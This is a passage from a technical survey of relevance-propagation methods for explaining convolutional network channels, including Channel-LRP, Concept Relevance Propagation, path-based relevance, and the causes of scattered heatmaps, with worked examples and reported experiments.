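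The propagation rule can also leave part of the pattern out of the heatmap. Under the z-plus rule, channel B's heatmap is (0, 1, 0, 1), which fits a channel that detects high values just as well as one that detects rises. The scores in the Unit-LRP paper likewise represent only positive influence on the activation.

### Whether LRP lacked channel-specific analysis

*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) defines a relevance for every neuron in every layer, so LRP can be used to analyze individual channels, although most people don't use it that way. Cho and colleagues introduce Channel-LRP on the grounds that LRP "does not provide channel-specific analysis", and a table in the Unit-LRP paper lists this as a shortcoming. Both papers cite the 2016 paper.

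The propagation rules also allow the pass to start at a channel instead of the output. If one removes everything above the channel, the rest is a smaller network whose outputs are the channel's nodes, and LRP works on it without changes. This takes little programming. The example code in *Latent Feature Attribution*, from the documentation of LXT, a software library for LRP on transformers, passes the starting value to the backward pass as an ordinary argument and records the relevance at each layer.

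Methods that start inside the network predate 2020. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) traced single activations back to the image with a different backward pass. Channel-LRP adds a rule for choosing the starting nodes. Cho and colleagues separately object that a set of scored points does not show the shape a channel recognises. This objection applies as much to their own Channel-LRP as to ordinary LRP.

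### Other ways to explain a channel's activation

Any method that explains a network's output can also explain a channel if it is applied to the channel's summed activation instead of the output. The table shows several of these methods applied to the small network.

| Method | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 from all nodes | (1, 2, 0, 1) | (-1, 2, 0, 1) |
| Z-plus from all nodes | (1, 2, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
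| Gradient times input | (1, 2, 0, 1) | (-1, 2, 0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | (1, 2, 0, 1) | (-1, 2, 0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of ones | (0, 1, -1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| Replacing each input by 1 in turn | (0, 1, -1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| Upsampled activation map | (3, 3, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

In ReLU networks, gradient times input equals LRP-0 for a channel, just as it does for the output. Noise makes LRP-0 unreliable in deep networks, but it is less of a problem for a channel in an early layer, because the backward pass crosses only a few layers.

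*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) pointed out that gradients can visualise a node in any layer, and that Zeiler and Fergus's method almost computes a gradient. Zeiler and Fergus set all activations in a layer to zero except one, then run the layers in reverse, applying each filter backwards. At a ReLU, the gradient blocks the signal where the ReLU was inactive in the forward pass, whereas Zeiler and Fergus block it where the signal being passed back is negative. Neither method by itself multiplies by the input, so neither gives contributions. For example, node A1 has an activation of 3, to which the two inputs contributed 1 and 2, but Zeiler and Fergus's method returns (3, 3).

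**Integrated gradients.** This method averages the gradient along the path from a baseline x' to the actual input x, the same path that conductance uses. If a(x) is the activation of a node, input i gets

(x_i - x'_i) ∫ (∂a/∂x_i) dα

where α again runs from 0 to 1 along the path. The scores add up to a(x) - a(x'). The average makes a difference for nodes with a bias. Take a node that computes max(0, x1 + x2 - 2) for inputs of 1 and 2, so its activation is 1. Gradient times input and LRP-0 both give (1, 2), which exceeds the activation by 2. LRP-0 balances this by giving the bias a relevance of -2. With a baseline of zeros, the node is active only along the last third of the path, so integrated gradients gives (0.33, 0.67), which adds up to 1.

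The baseline affects the result more than the choice between these methods does. If every baseline value is 1, which is the mean of the series, the second and third inputs of channel B each get a score of 1. The second input is the high value that ends the first rise, and the third is the low value that begins the second rise. LRP-0 gives the low value no relevance because it is zero. For a channel that detects a change, an average value is often a more sensible baseline than zero.

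**Prediction difference analysis.** Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, measure how a node's activation changes when part of the picture is unknown. For a patch w of the picture, the score is

a(x) - average of a(x with new values for w)

In the experiments, a patch of 10 by 10 pixels slides across the picture. At each position, 10 replacements are drawn from a probability model that predicts the patch from its immediate surroundings. A pixel's score is the average over all the patches that contain it. These scores form a heatmap for one node, and a channel's heatmap is the average of its nodes' heatmaps.

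One demonstration of relevance propagation used GoogLeNet, an image classifier with many layers. In a middle layer, one channel responded mostly to the eyes of animals and another mostly to the background. The evidence consists of selected pictures, so it illustrates the method more than it tests it.

The scores have the advantage of measuring actual changes in the activation, without a propagation rule. But the method underrates any part of the input that the model can predict from its surroundings. If a channel responds to blue sky, the model replaces a patch of sky with more blue sky, so the activation hardly changes and the patch scores close to zero.

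It is also slow. Analysing one picture took an average of 20 minutes with AlexNet, an older and shallower classifier, 30 with GoogLeNet and 70 with VGG-16. The first version, described in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling, 2016), used twice as many samples and took five hours with VGG-16. LRP needs only one backward pass per channel, but each altered picture changes the activations of all the channels at once, so a single set of runs explains every channel in the network.

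**Upsampled activation maps.** The simplest method stretches the channel's grid of activations to the size of the input. The project page for Channel-LRP, *Clustered Pattern of Highly Activated Nodes*, describes displaying the result either as a heatmap or as the original input with the areas where activation is below a threshold blanked out. The method needs no backward pass, propagation rule or baseline.

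The upsampled map has poor resolution because every input in a node's part of the map gets the same value. For channel B that value is 1 everywhere, so the map does not indicate a rise. In deeper layers the map may also miss inputs that affect the node. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, each node takes up 16 by 16 pixels of the upsampled map, but its receptive field is 196 pixels wide, so the pixels that activated it may lie well outside its square. An upsampled map can show roughly where a channel responds, and a backward pass or a series of replacements can then show which inputs in that area are responsible.

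### Active channels that do not affect the output

All these methods use only the part of the network below the channel, so they can't show whether the channel affects a given output. If the output weights on channel B were zero, the channel would have no effect on the output, but its heatmap would still be (-1, 2, 0, 1).

Zeiler and Fergus found that the part of a picture that activates a channel most strongly can differ from the part that most affects the classification. They moved a grey square across each picture and recorded, at every position, the total activation of the strongest channel in the last convolutional layer and the probability of the correct class. In a picture of a car, the strongest channel responded to text on the car, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. In a picture with several objects, the strongest channel responded to people's faces, but the probability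 fell most when the square covered the dog.

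## Which parts of the input reach the output through a channel

If the backward pass starts at a channel, the heatmap marks every part of the input that activates the channel, even if the channel has no effect on the output. To find the parts that reach the output through the channel, the backward pass must start at the output and continue only through that channel. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which Achtibat and colleagues introduced, does this by setting the relevance of all other channels in the layer to zero. The resulting heatmap is called a conditional relevance map. "Concept" is their word for the pattern that a channel detects.

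### Concept Relevance Propagation

Ordinary LRP already involves one selection of this kind. A classifier has an output node for each class, and the user starts the backward pass at one of them, which amounts to setting the relevance of the others to zero. Starting at all of them would mix the classes' heatmaps, so a positive score would no longer count as evidence for any particular class.

CRP makes the same kind of selection in hidden layers. A condition set θ lists what the user selects in each layer. For a picture of a dog it might be

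θ = {output layer: dog; layer l: fur}

where "fur" stands for the number of a channel that responds to fur. Node j in layer l then sends node i in the layer below the message

R_(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) · m_j · R_j, with m_j = Σ δ_jc, over all c in θ_l

Here θ_l is the part of θ that concerns layer l, and δ_jc is the Kronecker delta, which is 1 if j = c and 0 otherwise. The factor m_j is therefore 1 for selected nodes and 0 for the rest. If θ has no entry for a layer, m_j is 1 for every node in that layer. The rest of the formula is ordinary LRP, and the user can replace the share z_ij / z_j with the share from any other propagation rule.

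Each node in a convolutional layer has an index (p, q, j), for row p, column q and channel j. CRP checks only whether j is in the condition set, so it keeps or discards the relevance of a whole channel. Each position in a selected channel keeps the relevance it received from the layer above.

In software, this means multiplying a layer's relevances by an array of zeros and ones during the backward pass. Each set of conditions requires one backward pass. To map many channels of the same layer, a program can compute the relevances down to that layer once, then repeat only the pass below it for each channel.

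In the small network, the output passes relevances of 3 and 2 to the nodes of channel A and -1 to each node of channel B. Selecting channel A removes channel B's two values. A1 then passes 1 to the first input and 2 to the second, and A2 passes 2 to the fourth. Selecting channel B instead leaves only the contributions of B1 and B2.

| LRP-0 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
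| Through channel A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Through channel B | 1 | -2 | 0 | -1 | -2 |
| Ordinary heatmap | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Unlike the ordinary heatmap, the conditional maps distinguish the second input from the third.

A user can also select several channels at once. Selecting two channels in the same layer gives the sum of their maps, which Achtibat and colleagues compare to a logical OR. Selecting one channel in each of two layers gives only the relevance that passes through both, like a logical AND. The comparison with OR is loose because relevance can be negative. If one channel contributes 2 at some input and the other contributes -2, the combined map is zero there.

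### When the maps add up

The conditional maps of channels A and B add up to the ordinary heatmap because the shares depend only on the forward pass. Doubling a node's relevance doubles its messages, and messages from different nodes add. Combining the channels before the last step therefore gives the same result as combining them after it. This is true of all the propagation rules described so far, as long as every pass uses the same rules.

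The maps must also cover the whole layer, and every path from the input to the output must cross that layer exactly once. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* calls a set of nodes with this property a cut and proves that the relevances through its nodes add up correctly. VGG-16 satisfies this condition at every convolutional layer, but ResNet-50 does not, because its skip connections carry activations past some layers. Relevance propagated back along a skip connection bypasses the channels of those layers, so it is missing from their maps. Treating the skip connection as an extra part of the layer, with its own map, accounts for this relevance.

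This sum still matches the ordinary heatmap when biases and stabilising terms absorb relevance, because the ordinary heatmap is missing the same relevance. But a channel's map can then add up to less than the channel's relevance. With the epsilon rule and ε = 1, channel A has a relevance of 3.75, but its map adds up to 2.44.

Software often scales each heatmap to its own strongest value before colouring it, so a channel with almost no relevance can look as important as the most relevant one. Achtibat and colleagues avoided this in their comparison of button filters by scaling all the maps to a common maximum.

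CRP changes the backward pass and leaves the activations as they were, so a conditional map does not show what the network would do with only the selected channel switched on. In the earlier example, where channel C or channel D alone is enough for an output of 1, LRP-0 gives each channel a relevance of 0.5, so C's conditional map adds up to at most 0.5. With D switched off, the network would still output 1.

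### Conditional maps and maps that start at the channel

The two kinds of map differ only in the relevance that the channel's nodes start with before it is propagated to lower layers. Channel-LRP uses the nodes' activations, while CRP uses the relevance propagated back from the output.

| LRP-0 | Starting at all nodes of the channel | Starting at the output, through the channel |
|---|---|---|
| Channel A | (1, 2, 0, 1) | (1, 2, 0, 2) |
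| Channel B | (-1, 2, 0, 1) | (1, -2, 0, -1) |

For a single node, the conditional map and the map that starts at the node differ only by a constant factor, because a node always divides its relevance in the same proportions. For a whole channel, the output may weight the nodes differently, which is why the fourth input scores 2 in channel A's conditional map and 1 in the map that starts at the channel. Both nodes of channel B have a weight of -1, so its two maps differ only in sign.

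In some networks, CRP is less informative at the last convolutional layer. After this layer, ResNet-50 averages each channel over all positions and applies a linear layer, so every position in a channel has the same weight. Under LRP-0, a conditional map for the last convolutional layer therefore has the same shape as a map that starts at the channel, and the output determines only its sign and overall size. In earlier layers the weights vary with position, so a conditional map can be blank where the channel is highly active.

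The signs in a conditional map are also harder to interpret, because positive relevance can arise in two ways. The fourth input has positive relevance through channel A because it activates a channel that supports the output. The first input has a relevance of 1 through channel B because of the double negative described in the first section. Using z-plus below the channel removes the double negatives, so channel B's conditional map becomes (0, -1, 0, -1). This map is easier to read but no longer shows that the first input has any effect.

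### Choosing which channels to map

A layer may have hundreds of channels, and few users want to look at a heatmap for each. Achtibat and colleagues rank a layer's channels by their relevance for the prediction and compute heatmaps for the highest-ranked ones. Any layer that forms a cut can be chosen, and each splits the same heatmap differently. The researchers picked the layers for their illustrations arbitrarily from the upper, middle and lower parts of the networks.

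A ranking from a single input can be misleading, since a channel may have high relevance by chance. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) therefore selects channels by statistical tests over many inputs. The paper applies the tests to a convolutional network that predicts from a DNA sequence how accessible the DNA is in different cell types of the zebrafish embryo. For each sequence, it computes every channel's relevance for every cell type. It then subtracts the channel's average relevance over the cell types, because a contribution shared by all of them doesn't distinguish them.

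The procedure arranges the channels in a tree, with similarly scored channels close together. It starts with the whole layer and moves to smaller and smaller groups, testing whether a group's scores carry information about the measured accessibility that the rest of the layer lacks. The tree is necessary because two nearly identical channels add little to each other, so both would fail if tested separately but can pass as a pair. The procedure also limits the probability of any false positives in the tree.

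Only the channels in groups that pass get conditional maps. A viewer can often recognise what such a map marks in a photograph. A map over DNA is a string of scored letters, so the researchers also had to search for known motifs, the short patterns that regulatory proteins bind to.

### Relevance within a region

Adding up a conditional map over part of the input gives the channel's relevance within that region. For a region I and a channel c,

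R_I(c) = Σ_i R_i(x | θ_c), over all i in I

where θ_c selects the output and channel c. Because the scores have a common scale, one can compare several channels in one region or one channel in several regions.

Achtibat and colleagues used this to investigate a suspicious heatmap. VGG-16's ordinary heatmap for a picture of a safe highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where the picture had a watermark. They ranked the channels of one layer by their relevance within the band alone. The six most relevant channels responded to white strokes like those in written characters. A ranking over the whole picture would have mixed these channels with the ones that respond to the safe.

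A concept atlas applies such a ranking to every part of a picture. It divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then fills each superpixel with the colour of the channel that has the highest relevance there, and adds dots in the colour of the channel with the second highest.

One atlas explains the classification of a bird as a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The ordinary heatmap is strongest on the head, around the black eye and a red stripe. It does not indicate whether colour or shape matters there, or how the head compares with the plumage. The conditional maps give more detail:

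| Channel | Pattern, as named by Achtibat and colleagues | Where its relevance lies |
|---|---|---|
| 210 and 130 | dots | torso |
| 10 | red spot | head |
| 187 | black eyes | head |
| 19 | elongated dots and stripes | wings |

The dotted texture is the most relevant feature for this prediction, although the heatmap draws attention to the head. The texture's relevance is spread over a large area, so no single pixel stands out, as with the fur in the picture of a dog. In the atlas, the red-spot channel has the second-highest relevance in part of the tail, where the bird has another red stripe.

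The researchers note that the names in the table are their own interpretation of example pictures. The atlas shows which channel scores highest in each superpixel, but not by how much. Because it ranks signed scores from highest to lowest, a channel that counts strongly against the class rarely appears. In the small network, channel A would rank first at every input except the first, where the two channels tie, and the third, where both score zero. The atlas would not show that channel B cancels everything the second input contributes.

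### Splitting a channel into lower-layer channels

The same backward pass can also show which channels in the layer below contribute to the selected one. Instead of continuing to the input, one stops a layer lower and adds up all the messages that pass from channel j to channel i:

R_(i←j) = Σ R_((u,v,i)←(p,q,j)), over all positions (p, q) in j and (u, v) in i

Sorting the lower channels by this sum shows which contribute most. Repeating the procedure for each of those channels produces a composition graph, in which the points are channels and the width of each line shows the strength of the messages.

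Achtibat and colleagues drew such a graph for channel 102, which they call "animal on branch", in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. The input picture shows a bee-eater, a colourful bird, and the pass starts at the bee-eater class. They followed the two strongest contributors at each step, down two layers. Some of the lower channels seem to correspond to the branch ("wood (horizontal)" and "brown, knobby") and others to the plumage ("colorful feathers" and "colorful threads"). Channel 102 thus appears to combine a horizontal structure with something feathery or furry.

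A composition graph from CRP is specific to one picture and shows only the connections that mattered there. A picture of a squirrel on a branch might activate channel 102 through different connections. Other methods draw similar graphs from the network's fixed weights or from averages over a class. The CRP graph also reflects how the channel contributed to "bee-eater", as well as what activated it, because positions that matter more for that class have more weight in the sums.

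### Relevance as a sum over paths

Xiong and colleagues give a general theory of passes like these. Their normalised relevance measure starts with single paths from the input to the output. The small network has eight paths, since each of the four inputs has one path through a node of channel A and another through a node of channel B. The relevances of these paths are the eight numbers in the table of conditional maps. Dividing them by the output, 3, makes them add up to one.

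The relevance of a set of paths is the sum of their individual relevances. This gives three quantities, with names borrowed from probability theory:

- Joint relevance is the relevance of all paths that pass through chosen nodes or channels in several layers. For the second input and channel A, it is 2/3.
- Marginal relevance involves a choice in only one layer. For channel A, it is 5/3.
- Conditional relevance is a ratio, R(a | b) = R(a, b) / R(b). The conditional relevance of the second input given channel A is (2/3) / (5/3) = 0.4, so this input accounts for 40 percent of the relevance that passes through the channel.

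The analogy with probability has limits because paths can have negative relevance. Channel A's marginal relevance, for example, is greater than one. Adding a node from another layer can increase joint relevance, although Xiong and colleagues describe it as shrinking, as a joint probability does. The second input alone has a relevance of 0, but together with channel A it has 2/3. Conditional relevance can also fail. The relevance of channel A given the second input would be 2/3 divided by zero, and the theory sets such ratios to zero, even though the channel clearly carries some of that input's effect.

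The relevance of a path is the output's relevance multiplied by the share that each node on the path passes to the next:

R(n_0, ..., n_L) = R(n_L) · Π R(n_(l-1) | n_l), over the layers l = 1, ..., L

Here n_l is the path's node in layer l, with the input as layer 0 and the output as layer L. Each share depends only on the two nodes it connects. Markov chains, random processes whose next step depends only on the current state, have the same structure. A standard method adds up the probabilities of their paths without listing them.

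Xiong and colleagues prove that this method, message passing, also works for relevance. It starts with the output's relevance and moves down one layer at a time. In a layer where the user has chosen some nodes, only those nodes send messages. In every other layer, all nodes do. At the lowest layer with a choice, the messages that reach the chosen nodes add up to the joint relevance. This takes much less computation than following each path separately. Even a small digit classifier in the paper, with 784 pixels and hidden layers of 256 and 128 nodes, has about 26 million paths to each output.

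This procedure is LRP with masks, so the theorem identifies what the existing methods compute:

| Method | Quantity | Paths included |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LRP | R(input, output) | all paths between an input and the output |
| Channel relevance | R(channel, output) | those through the channel, from any input |
| CRP | R(input, channel, output) | those from one input through the channel |
| Subgraph LRP, for networks that process graphs | R(chosen nodes in several layers given the output) | those that stay within the chosen part of the graph |

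Despite its name, the conditional relevance map from CRP consists of joint relevances in this theory. Dividing the map by the channel's relevance gives the conditional relevances, which for channel A are (0.2, 0.4, 0, 0.4).

### Why normalisation matters

The theory requires every node to pass on exactly the relevance it receives. LRP-0, gamma and z-plus do this without biases. The alpha-beta rule does so only if α - β = 1, and otherwise multiplies the total by a constant at every layer. Such a constant is harmless within a single layer because it scales all the channels' scores equally.

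The unnormalised rule can inflate relevance at each layer, which causes errors when the relevance of different inputs crosses different numbers of layers. This is why the rule failed on the recurrent network in which only step 80 of 100 determined the label. Relevance that travels back to the beginning of the series crosses 80 more steps than the relevance of step 80, and a factor of 1.5 at each step multiplies it by about 10^14. To apply the theory to such a network, Xiong and colleagues unfold it into 101 layers and copy each input down to the lowest layer, so that every path has the same length. They treat skip connections the same way.

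Dividing each node's shares by their sum fixes an unnormalised rule, but it also removes the effect of ε from the epsilon rule. The epsilon rule's shares are z_ij / (z_j + ε), and without biases they add up to z_j / (z_j + ε), so the division cancels ε and leaves LRP-0. The shares don't add up to one before the division because ε absorbs relevance from weak or contradictory contributions.

### Finding the most relevant combination

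A natural way to find an important combination of channels is to take the most relevant one in the upper layer, then its strongest contributor in the layer below, and so on. A composition graph that follows only the top channel does this. Xiong and colleagues point out that it is a greedy search, which often misses the combination with the highest joint relevance. A made-up example with two upper and three lower channels shows how:

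| Joint relevance | Lower 1 | Lower 2 | Lower 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Upper 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Sum | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Upper 1 has the higher relevance, so the greedy search picks it and ends with a pair worth 2. The best pair is Upper 2 with Lower 1, worth 4. Taking the top channel of each layer separately also fails, since it gives Upper 1 with Lower 1. The greedy search fails when a channel's relevance comes from many weak contributors. Following the top two channels at each step, as Achtibat and colleagues did, would find the best pair here, but is not guaranteed to do so in a layer with hundreds of channels.

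The safe alternative is to compute every pair. The last two convolutional layers of VGG-16 have 512 channels each, so there are 262,144 pairs, but 512 short backward passes are enough because each one gives an upper channel's joint relevance with all the lower channels. A third layer of the same size would increase the number of combinations to 134 million.

For each of three pictures, Xiong and colleagues searched these two layers for the best pair of channels and drew a heatmap of the relevance passing through both. The relevance falls on the head or eye in a picture of a bird, on the fins in one of whales, and on the body in one of a tench, a freshwater fish. The ordinary heatmaps are less specific. Three selected pictures are weak evidence on their own, but the joint scores also correlated with the interaction between two channels under ablation far better than the sum of the channels'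 separate scores did.

Many channels in VGG-16 are highly correlated, so a pair of single channels may be too fine a unit. Xiong and colleagues also chose sets of positions instead of channels. They grouped the positions of a layer into eight clusters with similar activations and computed the joint relevance of clusters in an early and a late layer. In a picture of goldfish, the first and third most relevant combinations cover the bodies of two different fish, and the second and fourth cover the background. This grouping separates parts of the picture well but no longer shows which channels are responsible.

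### Tabulating channels by image region

CRP starts with a channel and finds the parts of the picture that contribute to the output through it. One can also start with a part of the picture and find the channels that carry its relevance to the output. Both results can be read from a single table with a row for each channel and a column for each region. Each row sums to the channel's relevance, apart from what biases absorb, and each column sums to the region's relevance.

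Filling the table with CRP takes a backward pass for every channel. The paper on entropic optimal transport describes a shortcut that needs only one forward pass for each region. It assigns 1 to the inputs inside the region and 0 to those outside, and then works upwards through the network. At each node, it computes the share of the node's relevance that would end up in the region:

share of node j = Σ_i (z_ij / z_j) · share of node i

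A node's entry in the table is this share times its relevance. If the region is the second input of the small network, the share is 2/3 for A1, 2 for B1 and 0 for the other two nodes. Multiplying the shares of A1 and B1 by their relevances, 3 and -1, gives 2 and -2, as before. B1's share is greater than 1 because LRP-0 allows negative contributions. The paper uses rules that exclude them, mainly z-plus, so that every share lies between 0 and 1.

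The test data were 200 photographs of cats and dogs from the Oxford-IIIT Pet collection, which marks the outline and head of each animal. The network was VGG-16, and the regions were the head, the rest of the body and the background. These are the median results under the z-plus rule:

| Region | Share of the picture's area | Share of the class score |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 21% | 42% |
| Body | 26% | 22% |
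| Background | 49% | 18% |
| Biases | none | 17% |

The head received 51 percent of the relevance that reached the pixels and 2.5 times as much per unit of area as the body. In the last convolutional layer, 24 of the 512 channels carried half of the head's relevance. In the last layer of the preceding block, 65 channels carried half. The ten leading channels for the head drew 76 percent of their relevance from it, and only three of them were also among the ten leading channels for the body. VGG-16 therefore seems to process heads and bodies largely through different channels.

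The numbers depend on the propagation rule. With a second rule, which divides relevance between positive and negative contributions according to how active each node is, half of the head's relevance passed through 31 channels instead of 24, and the biases absorbed 9 percent of the class score instead of 17. The head and body channels still largely differed, with two shared in the top ten. The sample also favours clear results, because the researchers went through 581 photographs to find the 200 and left out those where cropping had cut off the head or where the head or body was too small.

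In the paper's words, these shares are "not a causal test of the units", since no one switched any channels off. The shares may also depend little on which class is being explained. On a separate set of 50 photographs, the z-plus heatmaps for the network's top two classes ranked the pixels almost identically. The table is therefore better evidence of which channels respond to heads than of which channels distinguish breeds.

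## Why point-by-point importances are hard to read, and the remedies

Relevance propagation gives every input point its own score, whether the backward pass starts at a channel or at the output. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels with high scores often form a patch that a viewer recognises as an eye or a wheel. Scores on a time series are harder to interpret. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* that a single moment often means nothing to a person, and sometimes a whole set of moments doesn't either.

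### The complaint about isolated points

In 2020, Cho and colleagues criticized Channel-LRP, the method they had set up for comparison with their own. They argued that a channel detects a continuous shape, such as a dip or a W, and that an explanation of the channel should show that shape. Because Channel-LRP shows "points apart", they argued, users cannot read the marked points as a continuous stretch of the series and do not learn what the channel detects.

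Each node reads a continuous window of the input, but its activation may depend on only a few points in that window. A node with the kernel (-1, 0, 0, 0, 1) subtracts the first of five values from the last. The three values in between can form a dip, a peak or a straight line without changing the activation. For this node, two isolated points are the correct explanation, and a picture of the whole segment would suggest a shape that the node ignores. Trained kernels rarely contain exact zeros, but the influence of the inputs is still very uneven in deep networks. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) showed that influence within a receptive field approaches a bell curve, so the inputs that matter take up only a fraction of the field.

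Whether an explanation should show a shape depends on what the user wants from it. Relevance scores divide an activation among the inputs, and the series already shows the shape. Still, Cho and colleagues have a point about readability. Vielhaben and colleagues cite a comparison on time series in which users preferred similar training examples to heatmaps. Shapes may well be easier to use than scores, but that does not make them a more accurate account of the channel.

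The claim that Channel-LRP produces isolated points is based on example plots, and whether it holds depends on the propagation rule. Cho and colleagues describe LRP as the gradient multiplied by the input. This is LRP-0, which scatters relevance more than most rules.

In a workshop version of the paper from the same year, Cho and colleagues word the complaint differently, objecting that such methods cannot explain how a network recognises the selected points or regions. They apply this objection to Channel-LRP and to upsampled activation maps, which are continuous. Filling the gaps in a heatmap would resolve the original complaint but not this one, which requires a description of the pattern.

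### Why the scores scatter

Several separate mechanisms break up a heatmap. Some reflect what the channel computes, and others come from the propagation rule or the network's architecture.

**Inputs of zero.** Like the third input of the small network, any input of zero gets zero relevance under LRP-0. The same is true of the epsilon and gamma rules, because all three give input n a relevance of the form

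R_n = x_n c_n

where c_n is a factor that the backward pass computes. Researchers often shift time series to a mean of zero before training, so the series cross zero again and again, and the heatmap has a gap at each crossing.

These gaps can be unrelated to the pattern. For example, a node with the kernel (1, 1, -1, -1) responds to a fall. The series (1, 0, -1, -2) falls by one at each step and gives an activation of 4, with relevances of (1, 0, 1, 2). Adding 1 to every value gives (2, 1, 0, -1), which has the same shape and produces the same activation, but the relevances become (2, 1, 0, 1), so the gap moves from the second point to the third.

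Kernel weights of opposite sign can make point-by-point importances hard to read. A channel that detects a change has to compare neighbouring values, so it needs positive and negative weights next to each other. In the small network, channel B's own map under LRP-0 is (-1, 2, 0, 1). The first two inputs form one rise, but their scores have opposite signs, so a plot that marks only high scores shows the second input without the first.

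The z-plus rule removes the negative score, but its map for channel B, (0, 1, 0, 1), has two gaps instead of one.

When a kernel moves more than one step at a time (a stride above 1), it multiplies different inputs by different weights. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a 16 by 16 picture whose pixels all equal 1, and a kernel with rows (1, 1) and (1, -1) that moves two pixels at a time. Each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, so in every 2 by 2 block, three pixels get a gradient of 1 and one gets -1. The result is a regular grid, which they call checkerboard noise, even though the picture has no structure.

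Channel B has the same problem in one dimension. The gradient of its summed activation is (-1, 1, -1, 1) if both nodes are active.

A max-pooling layer keeps only the highest activation in each small group of nodes. Bach and colleagues' original rule for such a layer passes all the relevance to the node with that activation. If two nodes have activations of 5 and 4.9, the first gets a relevance of 5 and the second gets none, even though deleting the first would lower the layer's output only to 4.9.

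Cho and colleagues trained a network on hand gestures. It pools eight positions into one after the first convolution, and its second convolution has a window of 11. If the pooling groups do not overlap, a node in the second layer covers 88 first-layer positions. With max-pooling and the winner-take-all rule, the node would pass relevance to at most 11 of them. Each of those 11 covers 15 inputs, so the heatmap would have dense and sparse stretches even if the channel responded to a smooth curve.

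In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured how much fine-grained variation such operations add. They computed the frequency spectrum of gradients in ResNet-50, where high frequencies mean large differences between neighbouring pixels. The high frequencies became much stronger at each max-pooling step. An untrained network showed a similar trend, so the cause is largely the architecture rather than training. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced the effect.

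In a deep ReLU network, a small change in the input switches some nodes on and others off, and each switch changes the gradient. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between -2 and 2, using networks with a single number as input and 200 nodes in each hidden layer. With one hidden layer, nearby inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, the gradients looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

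They also proved that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2^L for a node L layers below the output. With skip connections and suitable rescaling of the activations, the correlation falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/√L.

This result is only indirectly related to noisy heatmaps, though it is often used to explain them. It concerns gradients at different inputs, whereas a heatmap shows different positions in one input. The two are related in a convolutional network because neighbouring nodes apply the same function to slightly different windows. The proof covers only networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken during training. Depth is unlikely to explain the scatter that Cho and colleagues saw in their gesture network, which has only three convolutional layers.

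### How much of the scatter matters

Muzellec and colleagues tested whether the fine variation carries information about the network. A gradient predicts how the output responds to a small change in the picture. They removed the high frequencies from the gradient and found that its predictions were almost as accurate as before, and far better than those of a gradient with shuffled pixels. Much of the fine detail therefore seems unnecessary for predicting the output.

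FORGrad, a remedy based on this finding, blurs the gradient before a heatmap method uses it. For each network and method, it chooses the amount of blurring that gives the highest faithfulness score on training images. This score measures how fast the class probability rises as the highest-rated pixels are added to an empty picture, and how fast it falls as they are removed from the original.

FORGrad raised the scores of all the gradient-based methods tested. This is partly to be expected, since it picks the blur that scores best on this same measure. The experiments also concern the network's output rather than single channels. They still suggest that some scatter can be removed without much loss, at least in pictures, where neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object.

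### Changing the propagation rule

The simplest remedy is to use a different propagation rule. For gaps in the importances, the rule at the layer next to the input matters most. Two rules that Montavon and colleagues recommend for that layer do not multiply the relevance by the input, so an input of zero can still receive relevance.

One is the w-squared rule, for inputs that can take any value. It divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, w_ij². The other, sometimes called the box rule, is for inputs with a known lowest value l and highest value h. It replaces the contribution x_i w_ij with

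x_i w_ij - l·max(0, w_ij) - h·min(0, w_ij)

This compares each input with the value that would have contributed least to the node, which is the lowest possible value if the weight is positive and the highest if it is negative.

The table shows channel B's own map under six rules. Propagation starts at both nodes with their activations of 1. The box rule assumes that inputs lie between 0 and 2.

| Rule at the input | Channel B's map | What is missing |
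|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (-1, 2, 0, 1) | the low value that starts the second rise |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (-0.33, 1.33, 0, 1) | the same low value |
| Z-plus | (0, 1, 0, 1) | the start of both rises |
| Box | (0.33, 0.67, 0.67, 0.33) | the sign of each weight |
| W-squared | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | any difference between inputs |
| Flat | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | any difference between inputs |

Each map adds up to 2, the channel's total activation. The box rule does best here. Its map has no gaps, and it gives the third input a high score because 0 is the best possible start for a rise. But its scores depend on the input range, from l to h. For a series with no natural limits, the user has to take l and h from the data, and one extreme value in the training set would change every heatmap.

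The flat rule produces the smoothest but least informative map. If channel B's kernel were (1, -1), it would detect falls, but the same activations would still give the same flat map. Kohlbrenner and colleagues show this trade-off in VGG-16. The heatmap keeps local detail when only the first layer uses the flat rule. It becomes coarser when the first three convolutional layers use it, and shows little more than where the object is when all convolutional layers do.

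The rules used in higher layers also affect scatter. According to Montavon and colleagues, a β above zero in the alpha-beta rule tends to make heatmaps sparser, so a user who wants to see negative relevance may get more isolated points. For pooling layers, they suggest dividing relevance in proportion to the activations in each group. The two nodes with activations of 5 and 4.9 would then get 2.53 and 2.47 instead of 5 and 0.

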